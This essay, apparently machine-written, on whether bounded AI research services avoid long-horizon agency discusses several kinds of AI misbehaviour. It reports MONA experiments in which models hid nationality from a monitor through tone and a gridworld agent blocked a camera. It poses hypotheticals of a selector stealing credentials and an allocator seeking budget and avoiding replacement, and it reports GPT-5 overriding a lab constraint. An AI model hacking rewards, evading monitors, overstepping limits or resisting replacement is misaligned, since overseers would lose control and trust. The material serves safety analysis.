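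In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced summaries that almost never triggered the monitor but still conveyed nationality through their tone. In two applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary presented these figures as reassuring for a Welsh woman and as a cause for concern for an English woman. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without knowing nationality.

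The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole, while one trained with MONA pushed in a single block as intended.

These results partly support the services reply and partly count against it. They support the idea that a shorter horizon can prevent unwanted plans, including plans that nobody has detected. But all the exploits occurred within episodes that had a fixed end, and in the first two settings the episode was only two steps long. The fixed end did not prevent the exploits, but training each step without credit from the next did.

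A selector trained on the total information from a whole run, like the network in Deep Adaptive Design, resembles the ordinary method. Suppose it can choose to run programs on the laboratory's computer. One program might collect login details while appearing to tidy files, and a later one might use them to read the supplier's database. Training on the total would reinforce both steps. With MONA, the first step would earn credit only if the overseer saw a use for it. The selector could still learn to start with a pointer test that shows which assay works, because an overseer could easily see why that test is useful.

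Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to be a formula written in advance instead of a person watching every step, so the score that Golovin and colleagues designed for the pointer problem might serve. It gives credit for preparation, people can inspect it, and the service calculates it before the experiment. But the score relies on the predictor, and Farquhar and colleagues warn about delegating approval to something more capable than the overseer. For instance, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary, correctly forecast a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the hack. Similarly, if the predictor correctly estimated how informative the supplier's database was, breaking into it would get a high score.

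### What the shorter horizon costs

MONA gives up good strategies along with bad ones if the overseer can't see their value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues' example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players at the time but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because no overseer would have approved it. In science, the equivalent loss would be an experiment that seems pointless to everyone in the field but would lead to a discovery. This loss would matter most to a laboratory that buys a selector for its originality.

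In the grid setting, a longer horizon generally improved performance but also made the camera trick more likely. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors it succeeded without cheating over some range of horizons. This suggests training a selector with credit from the next two or three tests, if people can work out how many steps a dangerous plan would need. They can count those steps in a gridworld, but probably not in a laboratory connected to the internet.

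Basing approval on results also undoes the benefit. In the loan setting, the researchers let a frozen copy of a model finish each task and used the resulting score as the approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to put nationality back into the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to it. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it rewarded each test according to how much information the rest of the run produced. This is easy to calculate from the records and would probably look more objective.

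MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming setting, a model could write a program that stored the expected answers to its tests instead of computing them. If one permitted action is enough to open the supplier's database, a one-step horizon offers no protection, and the menu has to exclude that action. Farquhar and colleagues presented their method as preparation for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate. For the systems of early 2025, they preferred better monitoring.

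### The objective and the acquired goals

These arguments are all about what an objective rewards, but a trained system may have learned to do something else. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the system won't attempt them. If its developers have given it a lasting character through other training, it may pursue plans that no reward in the current training encourages. Even a system trained one step at a time can act coherently over many steps, just as a language model trained to predict the next word can write a whole paragraph.

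Krueger and colleagues found a small example of this gap in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent designed with a one-step horizon behaved as if it were looking ahead. They used Q-learning, a standard method, gave future rewards no weight and left out the outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it mostly experienced cooperation after having already cooperated, when rewards were higher, and it credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one.

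Earlier training can affect how a model responds to a reward. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model gained by mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before the experiment, and that this habit determined which strategies it tried.

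A selector built on a general language model would start its first run with many such habits. If they included a lasting aim, an objective that ends after three tests would not remove it. The accounting program would still block a fourth test, but it would be less certain that the selector has no reason to look for a way around this limit, because that depends on what training produced.

Developers can check part of this by experiment. Farquhar and colleagues exposed the hidden use of nationality by changing only that detail and checking whether the decisions changed. Similarly, a laboratory could give a selector the same question, menu and budget twice, telling it once that this is the last run and once that fifty more will follow. If its objective ends with the run, it should make the same choices both times. Different choices would be good evidence that its objective extends beyond the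 run. Identical choices would be weaker evidence that it does not, because a system that recognised the test could choose the same experiments whatever its aims.

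## Can a chain of bounded services amount to one long-term agent?

A selector could pass this test every week while carrying out part of a year-long plan. The plan would then belong to whoever sets the selector's questions. If people set them, the services reply works as intended, but a laboratory could also give that task to another service.

### The same parts under other names

A model-based agent keeps a model of its surroundings and updates it from observations. It uses the model to forecast the results of possible actions, then takes the action that best serves its goal. A chain of research services can contain all the same parts. The predictor is the model, the shared log of results is the memory, the selector chooses the actions, and a question-setting service supplies the goals. Once these parts pass data to one another automatically, together they do what the agent does. Calling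 each part a service doesn't change that, and programmers usually write an agent as separate modules too.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar point in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. If any part that does useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of a human brain, and the combination can be as unsafe as any other agent. Ngo concludes that the model helps only if each service performs a specific task that people know about.

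Drexler accepts that people could combine services to produce any complex agent behaviour, including that of a single general AI. He also expects services to interact routinely in unintended and harmful ways. He takes some comfort from this, because researchers would have long experience of such problems before facing a very powerful system.

Scott Alexander, a blogger, asks in *Book Review* (2019), his review of Drexler's report, how far anyone can separate agency from cognition. Natural intelligences choose where to direct their attention and, at a higher level, which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to tackle first. An experiment selector makes this kind of choice within one question. Deciding which question to fund next month is a similar choice over a longer period, and defenders of the services reply have to explain who makes it.

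### Fifty weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory in the earlier example could put the work of ten tests into an instrument and then answer each question with one test instead of four. It runs its experiment-selection service once a week for fifty weeks, and each week it can do four tests or the equivalent work.

In version A, the staff meet every Monday, read the log, choose a question and approve a budget. In version B, a budget-allocation service reads the log, writes the question, sets the budget and starts the run. The staff judge this allocator by its long-run discoveries, meaning the number of scientific questions the laboratory has answered by the end of week 50.

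Both versions use the same selector, which chooses the same tests when given the same question, budget, menu and records. An auditor who examined only the selector could not tell which version of the laboratory it came from.

The allocator in version B, however, chooses questions and budgets to maximise

D = E[ d_1 + d_2 + … + d_50 ]

where d_t is the number of scientific questions answered in week t. The table compares three plans.

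| Plan | Answers by week 4 | Answers by week 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer one question a week | 4 | 50 |
| Build the instrument first | 6 | 190 |
| Build the instrument, then spend week 4 on winning a larger budget | 2 | 346 |

Work on the instrument takes the first two weeks and half of the third. The selector receives this work as a series of ordinary questions, such as which of four detectors is the most sensitive and which coating keeps its readings steady. Its inputs need not mention the instrument. The staff in version A could order the same work and also reach 190 answers, but the year-long plan would be theirs.

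In the last plan, a funding committee can double the weekly budget from week 11. In week 4, the allocator assigns the selector to find which of sixteen draft reports is most likely to persuade the committee, and the selector tests the drafts on volunteers just as it would test reagents. The laboratory gives up four answers that week and gains 160 later. A menu limited to bench tests would prevent this, but the allocator could still favour scientific questions whose answers the committee would like.

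D can also reward plans that keep the allocator in use. Suppose the staff are thinking of replacing it in week 20 with a process that would produce half as many answers. At four answers a week, the change would mean 60 fewer answers over the last thirty weeks, so any plan that leads the staff to keep the allocator scores up to 60 points higher. One commenter under Alexander's review described how this can happen without any wish to survive. If a tool's help matters to the problem, plans in which people lose the tool score lower.

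Another commenter there suggested that a service becomes an agent once it learns during use and has a model of the world that includes itself. David Krueger, who later ran the experiments on outer training loops, replied that getting feedback from the world and being able to influence it don't automatically make a system seek influence to get better feedback later. He thought people could build systems too short-sighted to do so. The selector is meant to be such a system, but the allocator isn't, because the staff gave it a score that covers the whole year.

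The records let the allocator act on this score even if no part of it runs for long. The laboratory could start a fresh copy every Monday, run it for a minute and shut it down. The copy in week 2 would read that the choice of detector was settled in week 1, and go on to the coating. A fixed function that reads a growing log can respond differently every week, although Drexler argues that fixed functions can't adapt their behaviour to another agent's purpose. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who summarised Drexler's report on LessWrong in 2019, raised a similar worry that a trained system with access to external memory might do its own planning in use, separately from the procedure that trained it.

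Erasing the log would make this harder but not impossible. The half-built instrument is also a record, and an allocator that knew only the week number could still follow a schedule made in advance.

Drexler's list of bounded tasks includes supplying resources, and dividing this week's money among this week's requests is certainly bounded. The allocator in version B also has an end point, since nothing after week 50 counts, but a year is long enough for it to benefit from acquiring money and influence. A task can therefore meet the definition of a service and still create the incentives that the definition was meant to exclude.

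### Why the whole need not have one goal

Drexler's main reply is that a set of rational parts doesn't have to behave like one rational agent. He starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Drexler observes that these conditions can be easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because a single choice can't conflict with another.

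Services that each have consistent preferences can be inconsistent as a group. To adapt a standard example from voting theory, suppose three allocation services vote on next week's project. One ranks the projects X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and no utility function can represent these preferences.

Drexler adds that services can help the client by competing for a task or criticising one another's proposals. The client can also consult one service without consulting its rival. Anyone who treats the whole set as a single agent assumes that the client has no such choice.

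This shows that a system of services need not maximise anything, but some systems will. In version B, a single score governs the choice of questions, and no other service competes with the allocator or checks its plans. The selector and predictor have no rankings that could conflict with the allocator's, so the laboratory as a whole maximises D about as well as the allocator can plan.

The laboratory could add rival allocators and critics. Drexler, writing about question-answering systems, discusses when collusion would defeat such checks. Collusion is easier when the actors are few and similar, when only some of them need to take part, and when they make repeated decisions that all of them can observe. A small group of services built on one language model, with a shared log of fifty weekly decisions, would meet most of these conditions. He recommends using many different proposers and critics,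 giving each only the information it needs, and running them as fixed copies with no memory of earlier cases.

A critic with no memory would be hard to draw into a long-running conspiracy, but it would also have trouble noticing a plan carried out over many steps. It might approve the detector question, the coating question and the draft reports one at a time without recognizing the plan they serve. Someone has to read all fifty questions together, and it should probably be a person.

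### Tropisms and plans

Drexler uses "tropism", the botanical term for growth in response to a stimulus, to describe how a whole economy of services would drift towards Bostrom's instrumental subgoals. AI systems avoid being discarded by being useful, and they acquire resources by providing something of value, or by theft or fraud. Competition improves hardware and software through many separate projects. Drexler points out that organisations in the global economy already pursue all these goals, and that we don't normally think of the economy as having a will. He also thinks it circular to argue that such a diffuse system would turn itself into a wilful agent to pursue the subgoals, since it would already need a will to do that.

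This distinction may not matter much to the people affected. If laboratories take over a town's electricity supply, the residents lose the same amount of electricity whether one system planned the takeover or it resulted from a thousand separate budget decisions.

Whether the loss comes from local incentives or from a planner matters a good deal to anyone who wants to prevent it. Local incentives respond only to limits that already exist. If the staff cap spending on equipment, these incentives will push money into whatever the cap doesn't cover. A planner that foresees the cap can act before it exists, and can accept a short-term loss to prevent the cap.

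In version A, the laboratory might drift over the years towards questions that attract grants, which would be a tropism. In version B, the allocator gives up four answers in week 4 to get a larger budget in week 11. No incentive within week 4 rewards that choice, so the year-long score must be what leads to it. Version B therefore has a plan, though Drexler's distinction seems sound to me as a distinction between kinds of system.

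Drexler sees no sharp line between maximising a utility function and reacting in ways that blind selection has shaped. If the laboratory tried many short-sighted allocators and kept whichever had the best year, it could end up with one that behaves like a planner, as Krueger's experiments suggest. Drexler calls for a study of emergent agent-like behaviour that would guide the design of stable, reliable and transparent systems of services, and would use what people know about agents to work out which systems might start to behave like them. The fifty-week case suggests examining whether any part of the system is scored on its results over many runs.

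### Work that does not divide neatly

Ngo doubts that people could build a competitive system from safe parts. He thinks more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can match a unified agent.

One reason is that many complex tasks don't split into separable subtasks. Ngo's example is writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing. He accepts that an advanced AI might have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify them, or even understand how they connect, because he expects connections learned in training to work much better.

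Choosing experiments is easier to divide into separate tasks than writing an essay, because the selector needs little more than a question, a list of hypotheses, a menu of experiments and a budget. Setting the next question is closer to Ngo's example. Whether a culture that grows twice as fast as normal deserves a week of work depends on everything else the laboratory knows and hopes to do. His criticism therefore applies most strongly to the allocator, which is also the part that gives version B its long horizon.

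Ngo also discusses a service much like this allocator, an overseer that combines other services to perform new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world and probably "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, and says the real disagreement would then be about how well such an overseer could compete.

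In the laboratory, one bounded service could forecast which questions are answerable, another could estimate their cost, and a third could draft a timetable. But someone or something still has to weigh the forecasts against the costs, and in doing so decides what the laboratory is trying to achieve over the year. Dividing the work further makes each part easier to check, but someone or something still has to make that decision.

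Another of Ngo's criticisms would also affect version A. He notes that many researchers expect to reach general AI by training agents through fairly unconstrained interaction with simulated worlds, as humans learned by interacting with the real one. He argues that these agents wouldn't be bounded in the way Drexler predicts, even if people used them as services. Drexler's answer, again, is that skills don't imply goals. If Ngo is right about a particular selector, the staff can limit what they ask it to do by controlling its questions, but it may have aims of its own that go beyond what they ask.

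Ngo partly agrees with the model. He finds it plausible that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do them all, and he thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with unbounded goals.

### Moving the goal one level up

In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't easily assemble an agent by connecting a planning service to one that executes plans and giving both access to the internet. Shah replied that nobody would have trained this combination as a whole towards one long-term goal. Its goals would depend on what people asked the planner to do. They could also read the plan before executing it, and check it against a model of what humans approve of.

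Dai's example was a request for a plan to cure cancer. The planner might finish its bounded task by writing a plan that involves deceiving anyone who could stop it and causing human extinction. A person reading the plan could reject it, but someone in a hurry to build a powerful agent might have the planner write its plan for a machine instead of a person. Shah conceded that the instrumental subgoals would still exist "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, but admitted he couldn't really say why.

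The fifty-week case suggests a reason. In version B, much of the plan is written down in the fifty questions, so a person who reads them in order could notice the draft reports in week 4. A single agent might never write down its subgoals. But this helps only if someone reads the questions and can stop a run, and Dai's impatient builder skips that step.

Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software and would want people to break it into narrower tasks. After rereading the report, he concluded that Drexler imagined senior decision-makers would have access to a powerful planning service and would probably restrict who else could use it. Safety would then depend on who had access, and McCluskey thought one of the weakest parts of the analysis was its assumption that responsible organisations would get such a service first.

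Training the services together could also remove the written questions. The commenter jvmncs pointed out that developers can do this by using errors in one service to adjust the others, and conjectured that a system trained this way from end to end would be equivalent to some utility-maximising agent. Shah broadly agreed that there is a spectrum between separate services and a fully integrated system, and expected the signals between jointly trained services to become harder for people to interpret. In the laboratory, the allocator might then send the selector a list of numbers instead of a question.

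But joint training doesn't by itself lengthen the horizon. Deep Adaptive Design trains a whole policy at once, but its objective doesn't extend past the run. A laboratory's services could be integrated and have a one-week objective, or they could be separate and readable and have a fifty-week objective like version B's. The integrated laboratory would be harder to inspect, but version B would have more reason to seek a larger budget.

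### Telling the two versions apart

An observer can learn a lot from who chooses the laboratory's next question. A staff signature proves little, since people who approve every draft unread have left the choice to the allocator. The observer could count how many drafts the staff changed or rejected. A count of zero might only mean the drafts were good, so the observer could also slip in a pointless question and see whether anyone objects.

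Anything that persists between runs can help carry a plan forward, including results, trained parameters, equipment, stored samples and written notes. Notes from one week's allocator to the next deserve particular attention because they can contain instructions as well as findings. The observer could run Monday's allocation with and without the notes and compare the questions each run produces.

The easiest test of who renews the budget is what happens when people do nothing. If the staff went on holiday for a month, version A would finish its current run and stop, while version B would start a new run every Monday until week 50 or until the money ran out.

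The top-level score is harder to observe, especially if the allocator is a general model that may have picked up aims in training. The observer should vary the end date given to the allocator. If the laboratory closes after week 3, building the instrument yields two answers and working normally yields three. With four weeks or more, building it yields more. An allocator that counts only the current week's answers will ignore the instrument whatever the end date, while one that counts the whole period will skip it when told three weeks and build it when told fifty. Telling the selector that this is its last run would not reveal the score, because the selector should choose the same tests in both versions.

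If the staff find that the horizon is longer than they intended, they can stop scoring the allocator on the year's answers and instead rate each proposed question before its run, as in the MONA experiments. The allocator could still learn to propose the instrument, provided the staff could see why it was worth going two weeks without an answer. It would gain nothing from testing reports for the funding committee unless the staff approved of that too.

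## What bounds do today's automated laboratories and data-selection systems have?

The yeast-testing robot from Settles's survey, built by 2004, already had most of the reagent service's bounds, but it ran its experiments without asking anyone. King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, used it to find which enzymes certain yeast genes were responsible for. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* gives the details. Biologists already knew the answers for all eight genes, so they could check the robot's work. The robot chose from a menu of 360 growth tests, each feeding one or two of nine chemicals to yeast that lacked one gene. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days. The researchers allowed five rounds, or ten days, because simulations suggested that five would settle most of the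 genes. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, the robot's rule minimised the expected cost of getting down to a single hypothesis, including the later tests that each result would make necessary. This rule produced the threefold and hundredfold savings over cheapest-first and random selection, and King's team found it competitive with human performance. For five of the eight genes, however, no permitted test could narrow the answer to one enzyme, because the chemicals needed weren't available.

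### Self-driving laboratories

Researchers call a laboratory "self-driving" if an algorithm selects the experiments and machines perform them without human intervention. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such laboratories as common in materials science, nanoscience, additive manufacturing and chemistry. In a typical campaign, the user names a property to maximise, such as the efficiency of a solar cell, and the algorithm varies a fixed set of ingredients or settings.

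The review measures how much this helps with the acceleration factor:

AF = n_ref / n_AL

The acceleration factor is n_ref/n_AL, where n_AL is the number of experiments active learning needs to reach a target and n_ref is the number a reference method needs to reach the same target. Suppose a laboratory wants a result in the top 1% of everything its equipment could produce. If it chooses experiments at random, it needs 69 for an even chance of at least one such result. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12. Adesiji and colleagues found a median factor of 6 in the literature, and the factor tended to be higher when the algorithm had more settings to vary.

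A second measure, the enhancement factor, compares the best results of the two methods after the same number of experiments. It starts near 1, before either method has learned anything, and falls back towards 1 once random sampling also finds good conditions. In the studies reviewed, it peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per setting the algorithm controlled, or 60 to 120 experiments for six settings. A fixed budget of that size therefore covers the period when choosing experiments helps most.

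One group in the review could test fewer than 100 sets of manufacturing conditions for perovskite solar cells. It used Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the result of each possible experiment, estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and picks a promising experiment. Within 85 sets of conditions, this method found four times as many high-performing films as evenly spread sampling. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller advantage. After 100 experiments, the expected results of its two best selection methods were 1.8 and 2 times as good as random sampling's.

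These figures probably overstate the practical benefit. The usual reference is random sampling, but a chemist working without a self-driving laboratory wouldn't choose experiments at random. The most common benchmarks also replay old data. The algorithm picks from a table of finished experiments, so it can't try a new one. The algorithm and the reference method work within the same limits, so the comparisons don't measure what an open-ended agent would add.

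Still, dozens of groups have built selectors that work on a question chosen by people, with a fixed menu and a limited number of experiments. Automated laboratories by definition do without the technician who runs each test, but they can keep the reagent service's other bounds.

### GPT-5 in a protein laboratory

Most self-driving laboratories use a purpose-built selector. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues instead used GPT-5, a general language model, to try to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open bacteria. OpenAI provided the model, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks provided an automated laboratory in Boston.

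GPT-5 designed plates that each tested 78 mixtures four times. A program checked every design against a schema, a set of rules for the plate's layout, controls, permitted reagents and their volumes. Some designs failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Designs that passed could go to the robots, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions and otherwise mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials.

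The laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cheapest mixture made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Another of the leading mixtures worked less reliably for other proteins, and the team could detect only nine of the twelve they tried. Smith and colleagues compare their result with a published recipe, but not with what a chemist or a standard optimiser would have achieved using the same robots, so it is hard to know how much GPT-5's choices contributed.

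The team expanded the list of reagents twice during the campaign. GPT-5 suggested so many new reagents in its human-readable laboratory notebook that the team asked it to rank them. Staff bought those they could find for sale and added them to the list for later rounds. Several ended up in the best mixtures. GPT-5 had also suggested some of the reagents used to set the published record before the team showed it that work.

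This seems a sensible way to widen a menu, because the request was in writing and people decided whether to grant it. But the notebook also let GPT-5 influence what it could do in later rounds. GPT-5 could use the notebook to carry a plan forward, as the allocator could with its notes in the fifty-week laboratory, although here the staff were reading it.

The second, larger change came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to a computer, the internet, data-analysis software, the paper describing the published record and the schema. Costs fell sharply and yields rose, but the team had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract just before that round, so it is not known how much of the gain came from the wider access.

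After this change, GPT-5's physical experiments still had to pass the schema, but it could gather information in almost any way that a computer and the internet allow. In the reagent example, a single menu covered both experiments and information gathering, and it excluded the supplier's database along with any untested chemicals. A version of that service with GPT-5's access could search for the database.

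The schema also did not enforce every limit. In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the required 2 microlitres of base buffer to make room for more of the other reagents. The mixtures exceeded the volume limit, but the robots made them anyway. The team found the error afterwards and added a rule against it. In another design, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. These were the only two fundamentally flawed plates among the 480, which is a good record, but in the first, the selector broke a limit because it restricted the design.

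Smith and colleagues also tried judging designs before running them, as the overseer does in MONA. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and scored each design. Some of the best mixtures came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and costs also fell in rounds with no scoring. The evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests a language model may be poor at predicting which experiments will be useful.

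### Robin and Kosmos

A research system can also choose more of its own questions. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, built at the research organisation FutureHouse, that starts with only the name of a disease. Given dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease and found a laboratory test for each. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on that process and listed thirty existing drugs to test.

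The researchers tested the top five and gave Robin the data. One of them, a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, looked promising, so Robin suggested a follow-up experiment and another set of drugs. The best of the next ten they tested was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that Japan has approved for glaucoma. Robin's analysis found that it increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, but a human analysis found only a 1.75-fold increase. Although both analyses found that the drug helped, a difference that large could affect which drugs a system tests next, so it is useful for people to repeat the analysis before another round.

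The question was narrow by the time anyone ran an experiment, mostly because Robin had narrowed it. People chose the disease, and Robin chose the mechanism, the test and the candidates. In the fifty-week laboratory, the allocator made choices like these. Robin had much less power than that allocator, because people picked which drugs to test and carried out the work. They also replaced the material Robin had suggested for the test with fluorescent beads they had available. The process has no set number of rounds and continues until a person is satisfied with a candidate.

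*Nature* published papers on Robin and Google's Co-Scientist in May 2026. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a system that uses Google's Gemini model to generate hypotheses. According to Nature Asia, both teams emphasised that a scientist would always be in the loop. Robin's developers may well intend this, but in 2025 they also had a practical reason for it, since Robin produced only outlines of experiments. Ghareeb and colleagues listed this as something to improve, and hoped that future versions would write protocols that people could carry out with minimal translation. A laboratory with robots might then need nobody to carry out the experiments.

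Kosmos, a later system from many of the same researchers, runs no physical experiments. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) give it a dataset and a research objective, and it works for up to twelve hours. In each cycle, it does up to ten tasks, such as analysing part of the data or searching the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

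One objective was to explain why certain neurons in mice are especially vulnerable in old age. Kosmos found that the gene *Atp10a*, which helps maintain the cell's outer membrane, was more active in these neurons than in hardier ones, but that its activity declined with age. It checked whether related genes made up for the decline and found that nine of them declined too. It then proposed that the damaged membrane marks the neurons for removal by immune cells. The researchers found the same pattern in an independent dataset, though the changes were smaller. Kosmos chose each step based on the last, as an active learner does, but it only analyzed data that people had already collected.

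Scientists who checked 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the results. Seven academic groups estimated that a full run did the equivalent of about six months of their own work. Mitchener and colleagues estimated about four months, based on the number of papers and analyses. The paper says experts need considerable time to work out which findings are true and important, and neither estimate allows for that time.

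The question given to Kosmos limits its work much less than the reagent service's question does. "Propose mechanisms" doesn't list the possible answers, so further analysis could always add something. Kosmos decides when it has finished, unless it reaches the time limit first. The dataset is a firmer limit. In a study of how cooling protects the brain, Kosmos tried to rule out one explanation for a chemical change, but this required measurements over time, and the dataset covered only a single point in time. A well-designed service would report the question as unresolved. Independent evaluators found that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims.

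Mitchener and colleagues present several of Kosmos's limits as problems to solve. The system can't fetch public data from outside sources, can't handle datasets much larger than 5 gigabytes, and doesn't let scientists step in during a run. Removing a limit doesn't always loosen the bounds on the system. Access to outside data would give Kosmos more options to choose from, but letting scientists step in would give people more control.

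They also treat longer runs as progress. Earlier research agents became incoherent after a limited number of actions, but the shared record allows Kosmos to continue for about 200 agent tasks. The number of findings that the academic groups judged valuable rose in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the twenty tested. Such results would give a laboratory good reason to run Kosmos for longer.

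### Choosing training data

Developers can also use a selector to choose how much of a language model's training text should be web pages, code, books and so on. They can train many small models on different mixtures, measure each one's errors on the same test and fit a curve that predicts the errors from the mixture. They then train the full-sized model on the mixture with the lowest predicted error. If each small model takes a thousandth of the computation of the full run, fifty of them add 5% to the computation.

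Data-mixture selection is an almost perfect example of the service described in the services reply. People choose the sources, the test and the amount of computation, and the procedure outputs the percentage of data to take from each source. Its main weakness is that a mixture that suits small models may not suit a large one. It also can't show that the model should be learning something else, because people decided what the model should learn when they chose the test.

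The Absolute Zero Reasoner, described in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), writes its own programming exercises and learns by solving them. Each exercise has a program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles a number, the input 3 and the output 6. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. The system checks each answer by running the code, so people don't need to supply any answers.

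The same model proposes the exercises and solves them. It attempts each proposed exercise several times, and the reward for proposing it depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

An exercise that the model always or never solves receives no reward because the model would learn little from it. If the model attempts each exercise eight times, one it solves four times receives a reward of 0.5, and one it solves once receives 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to exercises the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

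The best version with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics benchmarks, up from 40.2 before this training. That was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, even though those models had trained on thousands of exercises that people had selected. But in mathematics alone it averaged 39.1, while three of the four models trained on human-selected mathematics problems averaged between 41.6 and 45.8.

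Training the model to propose good exercises also made less difference than one might expect. In a test on a related model, the average score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4 when the researchers rewarded the model for solving exercises but not for proposing them. The score fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the model earlier exercises and asking for something different, so in this test seeing past exercises helped more than the reward for proposing new ones.

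The Absolute Zero Reasoner chooses its own exercises, but this doesn't give it a long horizon like that of the allocator in the fifty-week laboratory. The reward for an exercise depends only on how the current model does on that exercise, so a proposal earns nothing for making later ones more rewarding. The task has no natural end, however. As the model improves, old exercises become too easy and new ones become just possible, so training could continue indefinitely and stops only when people end it.

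Its menu is also looser than a list of permitted experiments. The model can write any program that gives the same output every time, as long as it avoids the software packages that a filter rejects. Such a filter blocks only the dangers that somebody thought to include. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future versions could get feedback from the web or even the physical world, where an overlooked danger could do much more harm.

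Zhao and colleagues also report that a version based on Meta's Llama model produced a worrying passage during an exercise, writing that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage is weak evidence of a lasting goal, since language models can produce dramatic text for many reasons. Zhao's team nevertheless concludes that such systems still need oversight and acknowledges that it didn't address how to manage them safely.

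### Which bounds are deliberate?

The table compares these systems on the reagent service's six bounds.

| System | Question | Menu | Budget | Horizon | Memory between runs | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot scientist | Set by people | 360 growth tests | Five rounds | Until one hypothesis remains | A model of yeast chemistry built by people | Robot |
| Typical self-driving laboratory | Property named by the user | Fixed ingredients or settings | Limited number of experiments | One campaign | Varies | Robots |
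| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Set by people | Listed reagents, later also a computer and the internet | 32 to 146 plates a round | Next round, with notes for later ones | Earlier results | Robots, after an automatic check |
| Robin | People name a disease and Robin narrows it | Tests and drugs found in the literature | Until a person is satisfied | Several rounds | Earlier results | People |
| Kosmos | Broad objective set by people | One dataset and published papers | Twelve hours | One run | What people supply | Kosmos, on a computer |
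| Data-mixture selection | Test chosen by people | Listed sources | Fixed computation | One training run | None needed | Training software |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Exercises set by the model | Programs that pass a filter | Until people end training | One exercise | Past exercises and what the model has learned | Software |

In every case, people wrote the overall objective, including the reward for proposing exercises in *Absolute Zero*. Every system also works within some limit on time, materials or computation, even when a person decides along the way when to stop, as with Robin. These limits are common because experiments cost money. They may still make a system safer, but people who set a limit to save money will probably raise it when experiments get cheaper or results improve.

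Approval of each physical experiment is much rarer. Only Robin has it, and the robot scientist worked without it in 2004. The services reply allows a bounded service to run its own experiments, so the lack of approval needn't count against it, but the service's bounds then depend more on the menu. At Ginkgo and in *Absolute Zero*, the menu is a program that checks what a model has written, and Ginkgo's program let a bad design through.

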